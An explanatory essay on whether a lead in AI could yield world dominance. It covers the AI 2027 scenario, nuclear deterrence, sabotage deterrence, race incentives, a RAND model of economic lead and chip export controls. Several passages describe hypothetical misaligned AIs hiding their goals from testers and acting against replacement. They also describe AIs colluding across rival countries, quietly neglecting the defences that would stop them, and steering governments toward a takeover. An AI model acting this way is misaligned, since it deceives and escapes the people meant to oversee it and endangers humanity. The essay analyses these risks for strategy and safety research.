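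In this scenario, people may still formally approve the AI's actions, but they have little real power to refuse, since a country that stopped relying on AI would fall behind its rival. Lifland puts the point of no return at the end of 2027, more than two years before the AI does anything openly hostile. China's AI is misaligned too, and the two AIs strike a deal that looks to both governments like a peace agreement. The AIs therefore never have to fight either country's army while humans still command it.

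This route works only if the AI can hide its aims from people who are testing for hidden aims, and can pass its goals on to its successor. Lifland thinks an AI that couldn't pass on its goals would have the strongest reason to escape, because the company would soon replace it with a system with different goals.

The scenario also assumes that one American company is clearly ahead. If three companies were level, as the interviewer Daniel Filan suggests, a misaligned AI at one of them might influence only a third of the government, and the other companies' AIs could watch for it. Lifland now thinks such a close race is more likely than the scenario assumed, but he doubts that influence would stay evenly divided. The government might come to trust a single supplier, and even a two-month lead is large during a fast takeoff.

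People could use the same route. Lifland says that a company with only a small lead in AI could probably crush its competitors if a government relied on its AI and followed its chief executive's wishes.

### The case that a lead could be decisive

The best-known argument that superintelligence would bring military dominance is in Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expects billions of AI scientists and engineers to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Armies without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed within years.

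Aschenbrenner's main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the US-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. If military technology advanced ten times as fast as in the past, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years at the old pace, but a one-year lead would equal only ten.

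The Gulf War is good evidence that a generation's lead in technology can defeat a large army. It is weaker evidence that such a lead can bring control of the world, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition did not try to govern the country. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out that the United States failed to impose its will on its opponents in Vietnam or on the Taliban in Afghanistan, despite far better technology and many years of fighting.

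Aschenbrenner adds that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a lead of months could be enough, because AI could go from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time. He expects the leader to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, makes a similar claim. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, the paper compares the power a country would have if it alone had superintelligence to the power of the Spanish conquistadors over the Aztecs. But the Spaniards conquered the Aztec capital with the help of tens of thousands of local allies, so the comparison also shows how much a small force with better weapons can depend on winning people over.

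### Near-peer rivals

In both arguments, one power has superintelligence and the other does not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main objection is that an AI able to overwhelm today's defences may not overwhelm those of a rival whose AI is only slightly behind.

They also cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier technologies that, like electricity, spread through the whole economy. Ding and Dafoe think it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mostly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. A country with better AI would still have to manufacture these weapons, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software.

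These positions are compatible, since Aschenbrenner could be right about armies that lack superintelligence, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could be right about rivals a few months apart in an ordinary race. They disagree about a takeoff that goes from human-level AI to superintelligence in a few months. In such a takeoff, a three-month lead could become a 32-fold gap in capability, and nobody knows whether that gap would be decisive. The answer may differ between hacking, where better software can have immediate effects, and conventional war, where the follower's existing weapons still count.

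### Buterin's argument for defence

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, applies the idea of a near-peer rival to *AI 2027*. He accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence arrives as quickly as the scenario says. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost unlimited power but leaves everyone else's defences much as they are, although it also has medicine curing cancer and even ageing by 2029. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

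Buterin mentions these devices because the AI in the scenario kills most people with engineered diseases. A disease dies out when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, telling people immediately that they are infected could cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5, for a combined 18-fold reduction. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so measles would just about stop spreading. But Buterin gives the combined effect as 10- to 20-fold, and at the low end measles would still spread.

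He is also optimistic about computer security. An AI that finds software flaws helps attackers at first, but developers with similar AIs can remove the flaws before they release a program. He wants people to have their own AIs to warn them when an extremely persuasive AI is manipulating them. These could help a great deal even if they were slightly less capable than the persuader.

These defences would not have to work perfectly. Buterin thinks a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI from attacking if it already held a powerful position and had much to lose. He lists three conditions for this. Local authorities must run physical security with systems that the leading AI does not control. The leading AI must be unable to hack all their defences at once. It must also not control public information so completely that nobody sees any need for defence.

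Buterin concludes that a large gap between the leader and everyone else is itself dangerous. He therefore wants AI technology to spread widely enough to preserve a balance of power, and he opposes racing to put one well-meaning company or country far ahead. He also wants to slow the development of superintelligence, because defences take time to install.

*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a discussion page, records a reply that Eliezer Yudkowsky made before he had read Buterin's essay. He objected to the general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI. He asked why nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of delusions brought on by chatbots. He added that even after a disaster, people often fail to prepare for the next one, and gave the response to Covid-19 as an example. This argument is about what people will do, and it leaves open whether the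 defences would work if people built them.

Lifland's answer was narrower. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario with him, had pointed out that nobody in it learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so people have no trustworthy AI to defend them. Lifland thought it mattered more whether people could learn to tell if an AI is aligned. To stay in power, the misaligned AIs would have to keep people from discovering the methods the AIs use to check each other. Lifland thinks a superintelligence could probably do this, but that having to do it might seriously constrain an AI only somewhat better than people.

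Kokotajlo gave the fullest reply. He agreed that a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in *AI 2027*, and that building a single dominant AI is not the only path. But he expects the leading companies to absorb or crush their competitors, so that misaligned AIs develop nearly all the new technology. Those AIs could fund many impressive defensive projects while quietly neglecting the ones that would stop them. He also thinks secure networks would not protect a country such as France from robot armies built by the United States and China.

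Tom Davidson of Forethought was more hopeful. He suggested that a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and compare them with a list from human experts. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be a warning sign. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what such a gap meant. Similarly, he said, people can see today that OpenAI is not adopting every reform experts would like, but they disagree about whether that is sinister.

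They also disagreed about how much time a defender would have. Kokotajlo thought that aligned AIs six months behind would probably lose, and said he would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier during the intelligence explosion. Even then, at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expected the extra work of aligning it to take more than three months. Davidson answered that a six-month delay seems tolerable if the leader needs years to build its factories and robots.

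Both estimates could be right at different stages. A six-month lead matters a lot during an intelligence explosion, but much less if the leader then has to spend two years on construction that everyone can see. Buterin's argument is therefore strongest when takeover requires a large industrial build-up and a trustworthy rival AI exists when the build-up begins. It is much weaker if the leading AI already controls the government, because the people who would have to order the defences would be taking that AI's advice.

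### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

A state with nuclear weapons can resist a leader with better AI as long as it has a secure second strike, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to inflict unbearable damage in return. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that this capability will probably remain possible despite advances in AI.

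An attacker could try to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, stop the rival from giving the order to launch, or shoot down whatever it launched. AI could help with each of these, for example by searching large amounts of satellite data. But submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Countries can also counter better surveillance with cheap measures such as decoys and netting over roads, and an attacker can't rehearse a strike on a rival's whole arsenal.

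The hardest part is that the attack must succeed almost perfectly. Suppose a country has 300 nuclear weapons, and an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number that survive | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 3 | 95% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 26% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 3% |

In a real attack, failures would not be independent, which makes attacking riskier. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, and a decoy that fools the attacker once could fool it everywhere. But experts disagree about whether an attack has to be perfect. Many academics think the surviving tenth of a large arsenal would still cause so much devastation that destroying the rest gains the attacker little. American policy has long rested on the view that losing two cities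 is very different from losing twenty. On that view, an AI that raised the attacker's success from 90% to 99% would matter a great deal.

Missile defence is also very expensive. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Extra decoys are often much cheaper to build than the interceptors needed to shoot them down.

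The main opposing argument is about cost. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* estimates that by the mid-2030s, AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. The $3.5 trillion system would then cost $350 billion. The leader could quickly build systems that are unaffordable today, while countries with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures. Decoys and missiles would become cheaper too, but mainly for countries with access to similar AI, so a near-peer rival would be much safer than a country far behind.

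Even economic dominance gives limited power over a nuclear state. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together are about 1,000 times as rich as North Korea. Yet they have not been able to dictate what Russia or North Korea does when its most important interests are at stake. The political scientist James Fearon takes a similar view in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). According to the editors' summary of his paper, AGI would give a state neither a reliable disarming attack nor a perfect defence, so that state still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

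A fast takeoff makes these conclusions less certain. Winter-Levy compares the time AI takes to produce a military advantage with the time rivals take to adapt. If the advantage comes first, rivals face a "window of vulnerability". A milder case may have occurred during the Cold War, when the United States tracked Soviet submarines better than people commonly acknowledge, though never well enough to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

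Rivals may not notice such a window. They would see a new network of ocean sensors or thousands of interceptors, but not an AI that suddenly understood data the leader had already collected. But governments are also slow to act on a breakthrough. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that reported with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and would risk their own country's cities by acting on the report.

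That hesitation protects rivals only while people make the decisions. A misaligned AI that controlled a nuclear power's government would have less to fear from that country's own arsenal. It might not value the cities that a foreign power could threaten, but it would still value its data centres and power supply, at least until it could rebuild them without help. Most research on deterrence concerns contests between states and offers little guidance on an opponent of this kind. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare people trying to predict whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how people might defeat them.

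AI could also make nuclear war more likely without making any arsenal vulnerable. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI that reliably locates submarines could make a state less confident that it can retaliate. A government that fears losing its weapons may put them on higher alert or let lower-ranking officers launch them, which increases the risk of an accident. Delegating decisions to AI also carries risks. In a King's College London study described in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), language models chose to use nuclear weapons 95% of the time in simulated crises. AI might advise differently in a real crisis than in a simulation with nothing at stake, but the result is a reason to test such advice before trusting it.

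### Attack and sabotage before the lead is decisive

A state that expects a rival to gain a DSA may try to prevent it while it still can. Aschenbrenner expects the incentive to strike first to be enormous until the leader has turned its AI into better weapons and defences.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would start such a war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's AI programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a state might do so again if it could see a rival's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion. Taiwan is another possible cause of war, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory.

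The leader in AI could provoke an attack even if it couldn't disarm its rivals. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller emphasizes that political leaders act on what they believe about AI, and a false belief that a rival is about to neutralize their nuclear weapons could lead them to attack. AI capabilities are also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so each side could misjudge the other's strength, and both could expect to win a war.

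Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use the threat of sabotage to prevent a race. They call their proposal "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, each major power would expect its rivals to disrupt any project that came close to superintelligence. The rivals would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks if that failed, and physically attack data centres only as a last resort. Knowing this, no power would try to build a superintelligence by itself.

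Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence of this kind deserves study, but they doubt it could last. Damaging a large data centre does not erase better algorithms or stop chips from improving, so projects would eventually need less equipment and be easier to hide. MAIM could therefore slow AI development for a while but probably not stop it permanently.

MAIM could also become more dangerous over time. Companies will probably use AI to fix flaws in their own security, which would make sabotage and hacking less effective. If those options failed, only physical attack would remain, and a state might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a superintelligence there. MAIM also requires every major power to understand the threat in advance and to believe that the others would carry it out. Nuclear deterrence has the same weakness, but the number of missiles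 changes slowly, while the level of AI that counts as dangerous would keep changing.

A country that fears such attacks can protect and conceal its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals by sharing information or technology, all of which Mueller discusses. Concealment makes an attack harder but also gives rivals more reason to suspect the worst. Threats to retaliate against covert sabotage are hard to make credible, since the victim may not know who did it.

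### Racing and agreements

The prospect of a DSA also encourages states to race, even if they would all prefer that nobody did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the choice with payoffs for one country, where a higher number is better for that country. They intend the numbers mainly to show the order of its preferences.

| The country's choice | If its rival holds back | If its rival races |
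|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, according to supporters of racing | 4 | 2 |
| Race, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 1 |

Supporters of racing think it is the better choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing alone is less beneficial than supporters assume, because winning may not bring a decisive strategic advantage. They also argue that the outcome is worse than supporters assume when both sides race, because hurried development makes misaligned AI and nuclear war more likely.

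These changes alone do not make restraint the better choice. If the rival races, racing is still worth 1 and holding back 0, and if the rival holds back, racing is no worse than holding back. The case for restraint therefore depends on their further claim that a country's decision affects its rival's. Suppose the rival is certain to race if the country does, so that racing is worth 1. If the rival races with probability p when the country holds back, holding back is worth 3 × (1 − p), which is more than 1 as long as p is below two-thirds. With the payoffs assumed by those who favour racing, p would have to be below one-third.

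A credible agreement could lower p. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want countries to verify each other's compliance and punish violations, perhaps with severe economic sanctions. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on some dangers during the Cold War despite their rivalry.

Aschenbrenner thinks such an agreement would be very unstable. In the 1980s, both superpowers kept thousands of nuclear weapons after making cuts, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a secret project could overturn the balance. He wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of about two years first, then offer China a deal that includes a promise not to interfere in its affairs. But pursuing such a lead could itself provoke an attack, and China would have to trust that promise after losing the power to enforce it.

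The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe also doubt that traditional arms control would work. Commercial and military AI may be almost identical, so inspectors would need deep access to military and commercial secrets. According to the editors' introduction to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizably different from civilian AI, for instance through separate hardware. That could reduce misunderstandings between armies, but it would do less about an intelligence explosion inside a civilian laboratory, where the danger comes from the AI's general capability.

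### Less time to strike and more reason to

A faster takeoff gives a rival more reason to attack pre-emptively, because the leader's AI improves more during any delay. If the leader's AI doubles in capability every six months, it will become 1.4 times as capable while a rival government spends three months checking its intelligence reports. If progress is ten times as fast, it will become 32 times as capable in that time. The government could reasonably fear that waiting for better evidence would leave it unable to act.

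A faster takeoff also leaves less time to prepare an attack. A government has to notice what is happening, agree on what it means, plan a response and consider the risk of nuclear war. If this takes six months, the government would be ready a tenth of the way through a five-year takeoff, but only at the end of a six-month one. A project that needs only software and existing chips may also be hard for outsiders to notice.

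The risk of war may be highest when takeoff takes perhaps one to three years, long enough for rivals to see the danger but too short for them to catch up or negotiate. If takeoff took only weeks, most rivals would probably be too late to attack unless they had prepared. Governments that expect such a fast takeoff might plan to attack at the first sign of one, and a false alarm could then start a war.

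Researchers disagree about whether speed is destabilizing overall. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a faster and more open race could make miscalculation less likely. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, replies in the same collection that fast competition leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but a race for a decisive advantage gives every competitor a reason to hide its progress. A quick race would probably shorten the uncertain period but make it more dangerous, because governments would have less time to correct mistakes.

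## How dominance could arise in a slow takeoff

A takeoff that lasts a decade gives rivals time to catch up, but it also gives the leader time to become much richer than they are. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, examines when that would happen. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as one where a lead in AI keeps widening on its own and the follower cannot restore the balance in time to matter.

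A country with such an advantage would still face the military obstacles to taking over. It would not need to start far ahead, because the outcome depends on whether its lead grows or shrinks afterwards.

### The gaps between leader and follower

Sytsma models two blocs, a leader and a follower with four gaps between them, in a world where AI can do any work a human can.

| Gap | What it compares | What widens it | What narrows it |
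|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | How productive each worker or AI is | Self-improvement, learning from use | Copying |
| Deployment | How much labour each bloc uses, human and AI | Better technology | Imitation, saturated markets, scarce hardware |
| Hardware | Chips, data centres and power for running AI | Investment from higher income | The follower's own investment |
| Capital | Buildings, machines and other assets | Higher income | Depreciation |

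Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so when a gap doubles, a leader that was twice as good becomes four times as good. The income gap depends on the others:

income gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology gap + deployment gap)

Suppose the leader suddenly has technology twice as good and uses twice as much labour. Its income per person is at first about 2.6 times the follower's. The ratio rises towards 4 as the leader invests that income in buildings and machines, and gets there almost at once if investment adjusts quickly. Slow investment only delays this rise. If the leader lacks the hardware to run all the AI it wants to use, the hardware gap replaces the deployment gap in the formula.

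After the initial head start fades, each gap changes at a rate that depends on the gaps themselves:

- change in technology gap = λ₁ × technology gap + β × deployment gap
- change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λ₂ × deployment gap
- change in hardware gap = μ × income gap + λ₃ × hardware gap

These symbols are unrelated to the λ and β in the equation for software progress. A negative λ means a gap closes by itself as the follower copies and invests. At λ = −0.2, the gap halves in about three and a half years. β measures how much AI improves through use, ρ measures how far better technology leads to wider use, and μ measures how strongly extra income adds to hardware. When hardware runs short, a further term pulls deployment back to what the hardware can support.

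### Three loops that can widen a lead

| Loop | How it works | The lead widens if |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving technology | Better AI speeds up the leader's research by more than copying helps the follower | λ₁ > 0 |
| Learning from deployment | AI in use produces data and experience that improve it, which leads to more use | β × ρ > λ₁ × λ₂ |
| Reinvested income | Higher income buys hardware, which runs more AI, which improves the technology and raises income again | β × μ > λ₁ × (λ₃ + μ) |

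Any positive λ₁ is enough to make the lead widen, because Sytsma assumes that λ₂ is always negative. This makes λ₁ × λ₂ negative, and β × ρ is never negative. The condition for reinvested income applies when hardware is scarce and investment adjusts quickly. When investment adjusts slowly, the condition is more complicated, but the loop works the same way.

A lead can also widen when technology spreads freely. Suppose copying and imitation alone would shrink the technology and deployment gaps by about 20% a year (λ₁ = λ₂ = −0.2). If β and ρ are both 0.1, the gaps still shrink by about 10% a year. If both are 0.3, the gaps grow by about 10% a year. A twofold lead in technology and deployment then becomes fourfold after 7 years, 16-fold after 14 and 256-fold after 21.

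The leader would probably run short of hardware long before that. Scarce hardware slows the leader, but it can also protect the lead because the richer bloc can afford to buy more. With λ₁ and λ₃ at −0.2 and μ at 0.05, β has to exceed 0.6 for the lead to widen. If the leader invests twice as eagerly (μ = 0.1), β only has to exceed 0.2.

### What happened in the simulations

Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and each simulation covered 20 years. The table gives the results for the shortest and longest head starts.

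| Head start | Investment | Lead shrinks | Lead widens, but income gap stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |

To become 100 times as rich as the follower in 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. If the leader then spent a tenth of one year's income on hardware, the follower would have to spend its entire income for ten years to match it.

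The lead shrank in about 20% of runs regardless of the length of the head start, because the conditions under which the three loops widen a lead depend only on the strength of the feedbacks, not on the lead's initial size. When the lead does widen, a longer head start makes it larger by year 20.

A widening lead can also be small. In the runs where the lead widened without reaching 100-fold, the leader was on average about 30% richer after 20 years. These runs count as a decisive economic advantage by Sytsma's definition, although few people living through one would consider the lead decisive.

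Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had self-improving technology. Reinvested income drove 80 of the others, and learning from deployment drove 2. The runs with self-improving technology took about ten years on average to reach that gap. According to Sytsma's own summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, some took only three years, while the median for the other runs was about 14.5.

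Sytsma calls any positive λ₁ an intelligence explosion, but the explosion can be slow. At λ₁ = 0.1, a technology gap with no other feedback takes seven years to double. The returns to research effort, r, are a separate quantity. If r is above 1, AI progress accelerates for both blocs, but λ₁ is positive only if this acceleration widens the gap faster than copying closes it.

### What the follower could do

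Sytsma also tested whether the follower could still prevent a hundredfold gap by acting once the leader was five times as rich. One response, denial, restricts the leader's access to computing power and supplies, which slows its research and its construction of data centres. The other, containment, keeps the leader's AI out of other countries through technical standards and rules on what governments may buy.

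| Response | Hundredfold gaps prevented, with self-improving technology | Hundredfold gaps prevented, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-improving technology and 6.9 years without it. Denial was more effective when it started earlier. With self-improving technology, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if the follower began it while the income gap was still small.

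The difference between the two columns depends partly on how effective Sytsma assumed denial could be. Strong denial lowers λ₁ by 0.06, but λ₁ can be as high as 0.5, so the technology still improves itself in most runs. A policy that cut λ₁ by more would have done better. The results without self-improving technology come from only about 80 runs.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma drew each value uniformly from a chosen range. The range for λ₁ runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of draws are positive, and the lead widens by construction in all of those. A different range would have given different results.

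The published counts allow a rough correction. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λ₁, and 1,942 of them, or 78%, reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did, or about 5%. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that λ₁ is positive, and accepts Sytsma's other ranges, should therefore expect a hundredfold gap about 20% of the time instead of 51%.

The upper limit of 0.5 is doubtful. Sytsma derives it from Forethought's work on software explosions, assuming that software progress becomes four times as fast, that half of the extra progress improves the bloc's technology as a whole, and that a quarter of this survives copying. This calculation gives the speed at which the gap widens, but λ₁ is that speed divided by the size of the gap. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

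Sytsma also assumes that the strength of every feedback stays constant. But a follower far behind has more to copy, so catching up may become easier as the gap grows. Sytsma notes that the lead would then level off at a very large but finite size. The income gap is also measured per person. If the follower had four times as many people as the leader, a hundredfold gap per person would be a 25-fold gap in total income.

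The model leaves out war, misaligned AI and alliances, through which several followers could pool their markets and research. The simulations therefore show that a modest lead could grow into economic dominance over a decade or more, but not how likely this is.

### One country outgrowing the rest of the world

To dominate the world, a leader would have to outgrow all its rivals. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that a country might do this without attacking anyone.

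Today, countries that grow at the same rate keep the same share of world output. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which then produce more output. Growth may then speed up as the economy gets larger, although Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much. If growth does speed up with size, the larger of two separate economies gains a growing share of their combined output. In the table, each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, and the leader starts with 60% of world output and a growth rate of 10% a year.

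| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The leader's output would become infinite in year 10, so growth has to slow before then. But over the first five years the leader's share of world output rises by only seven percentage points, and the argument doesn't require AI to become superintelligent quickly.

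The leader must start with more than half of world output. If it has less, the other countries can trade with one another and outgrow it as a bloc. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would be 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

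No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on factories and machines in many countries. Davidson thinks a leader might still accept a large temporary loss of output to cut its rivals off, or threaten to do so to get better terms of trade. A bloc might also hesitate because some of its members could later be left behind in the same way. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. A shared ideology or credible promises could hold the bloc together, and a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

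Forethought considers the spread of technology the most serious objection. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. German workers could follow an AI's instructions to build better robots in German factories, and Germany would then have both the robots and the means to make more. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. The most likely way would be for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

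Kokotajlo disagreed in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He argued that if the leader's economy moves 100 times as fast as before, foreign engineers reverse-engineering its products will still work at human speed, and whatever they copy will be obsolete by the time they finish. Davidson answered that countries with AI of their own would copy faster too. Kokotajlo was imagining a leader with superintelligence months before anyone else, and Davidson accepted that copying might then be too slow. But he added that if AI software stopped improving while factories still needed years to expand, followers would have AI about as good as the leader's and time to catch up.

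The spread of technology is therefore a bigger obstacle to dominance in a slow takeoff, when followers have good AI while there is still much left to copy. A leader would then depend more on trade restrictions and less on its head start. Other companies could also demand a share of the gains. Davidson's example is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. It could wait six months and deal with the leader's rival instead. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligence would get around such a company by buying it, copying its machines or hacking it.

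A temporary economic lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system, its rivals could later match its technology but not its resources. It is unclear whether a country with 60% could claim nearly everything, since others would have good reason to resist.

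Davidson thinks a single company could also outgrow the world, but that this is less likely. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI and would have to build up more physical capital than everyone else before losing it. If it started with $1 trillion of physical capital and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. Davidson had estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double after AGI. At that pace, the company would have less than $2 trillion after nine months, although Davidson later thought faster doubling more plausible after a software intelligence explosion.

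### Whether American chip controls act on these loops

American policy on chips became looser and then stricter during 2026. In January, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Commerce Department began to judge licences for certain chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The rule, published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States.

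Chinese companies had been able to use advanced chips in foreign data centres without importing them. In November, the department restricted this too. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters now need a licence for chips they know will go into a data centre providing significant computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly the capacity of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a tiny fraction of a leading company's supply. Data centres already providing such services have 90 days to obtain a licence.

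Congress may go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leaders in both chambers have agreed to add three chip export bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, though the older H200 could still be sold there case by case. Lawmakers have been promoting the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track advanced chips to prevent smuggling, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). None of this was law in early December.

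These controls act most directly on the hardware gap, by making it harder for China to catch up. In Sytsma's model, this moves λ₃ closer to zero. Suppose λ₁ is −0.2, β is 0.5 and μ is 0.05. The American lead then shrinks if λ₃ is −0.2, but widens if controls move λ₃ to −0.15. In both cases the gaps change slowly, by less than 2% a year in the long run. With feedbacks this weak, controls could preserve a lead for a long time without turning it into dominance.

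With fewer chips, Chinese companies learn less from deploying AI and can run fewer experiments, so the controls weaken the other two loops in China as well. The controls do much less to stop the spread of ideas, which Davidson considers the main obstacle to outgrowing the world. They also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, which could eventually close the hardware gap faster.

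Strong denial succeeds in Sytsma's simulations, where the follower restricts the leader. The United States leads in AI and is restricting a follower, so this success is not evidence that American controls will work. The roles could reverse if China built data centres and deployed AI faster than the United States. In a summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma describes this as a possible way to gain an advantage that does not depend on having the best models, and concludes that export controls may be "necessary but not sufficient".

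The controls would also have to last. Without self-improving technology, the leader typically needed more than 14 years to become 100 times as rich, but the proposed ban on Blackwell chips is guaranteed for only 18 months.

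## Whether later AGIs matter if takeoff is fast

A leader that needs a decade to outgrow its rivals leaves them time to build AGIs of their own. If takeoff lasts only days or months, the first AGI might settle the future before anyone finishes a second one. This suggests the following argument:

1. Takeoff is fast.
2. The first AGI can therefore take over the world before a second AGI exists.
3. The first AGI is misaligned.
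4. It uses its power to take over.
5. Humanity dies out soon afterwards.
6. It therefore makes no difference what later AGIs would have been like.

None of the best-known writers on AI risk makes exactly this argument, which is inferred from premises that some of them hold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, comes closest. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that AI as general as a human would probably lead quickly to superintelligence, which would very likely have the wrong goals and soon gain a decisive strategic advantage. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene forcefully soon.

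Byrnes similarly wrote in *My AGI Threat Model* (2021) that if humanity is doomed under slow takeoff, it is "even more doomed under fast takeoff". But he describes a slow takeoff with many AGIs, in which more and more groups train misaligned systems and the accidents get worse over several years. Much of the danger in this scenario comes from the number of groups that nobody can monitor, and a fast takeoff could reduce that danger if the first AGI were aligned and far enough ahead to stop them.

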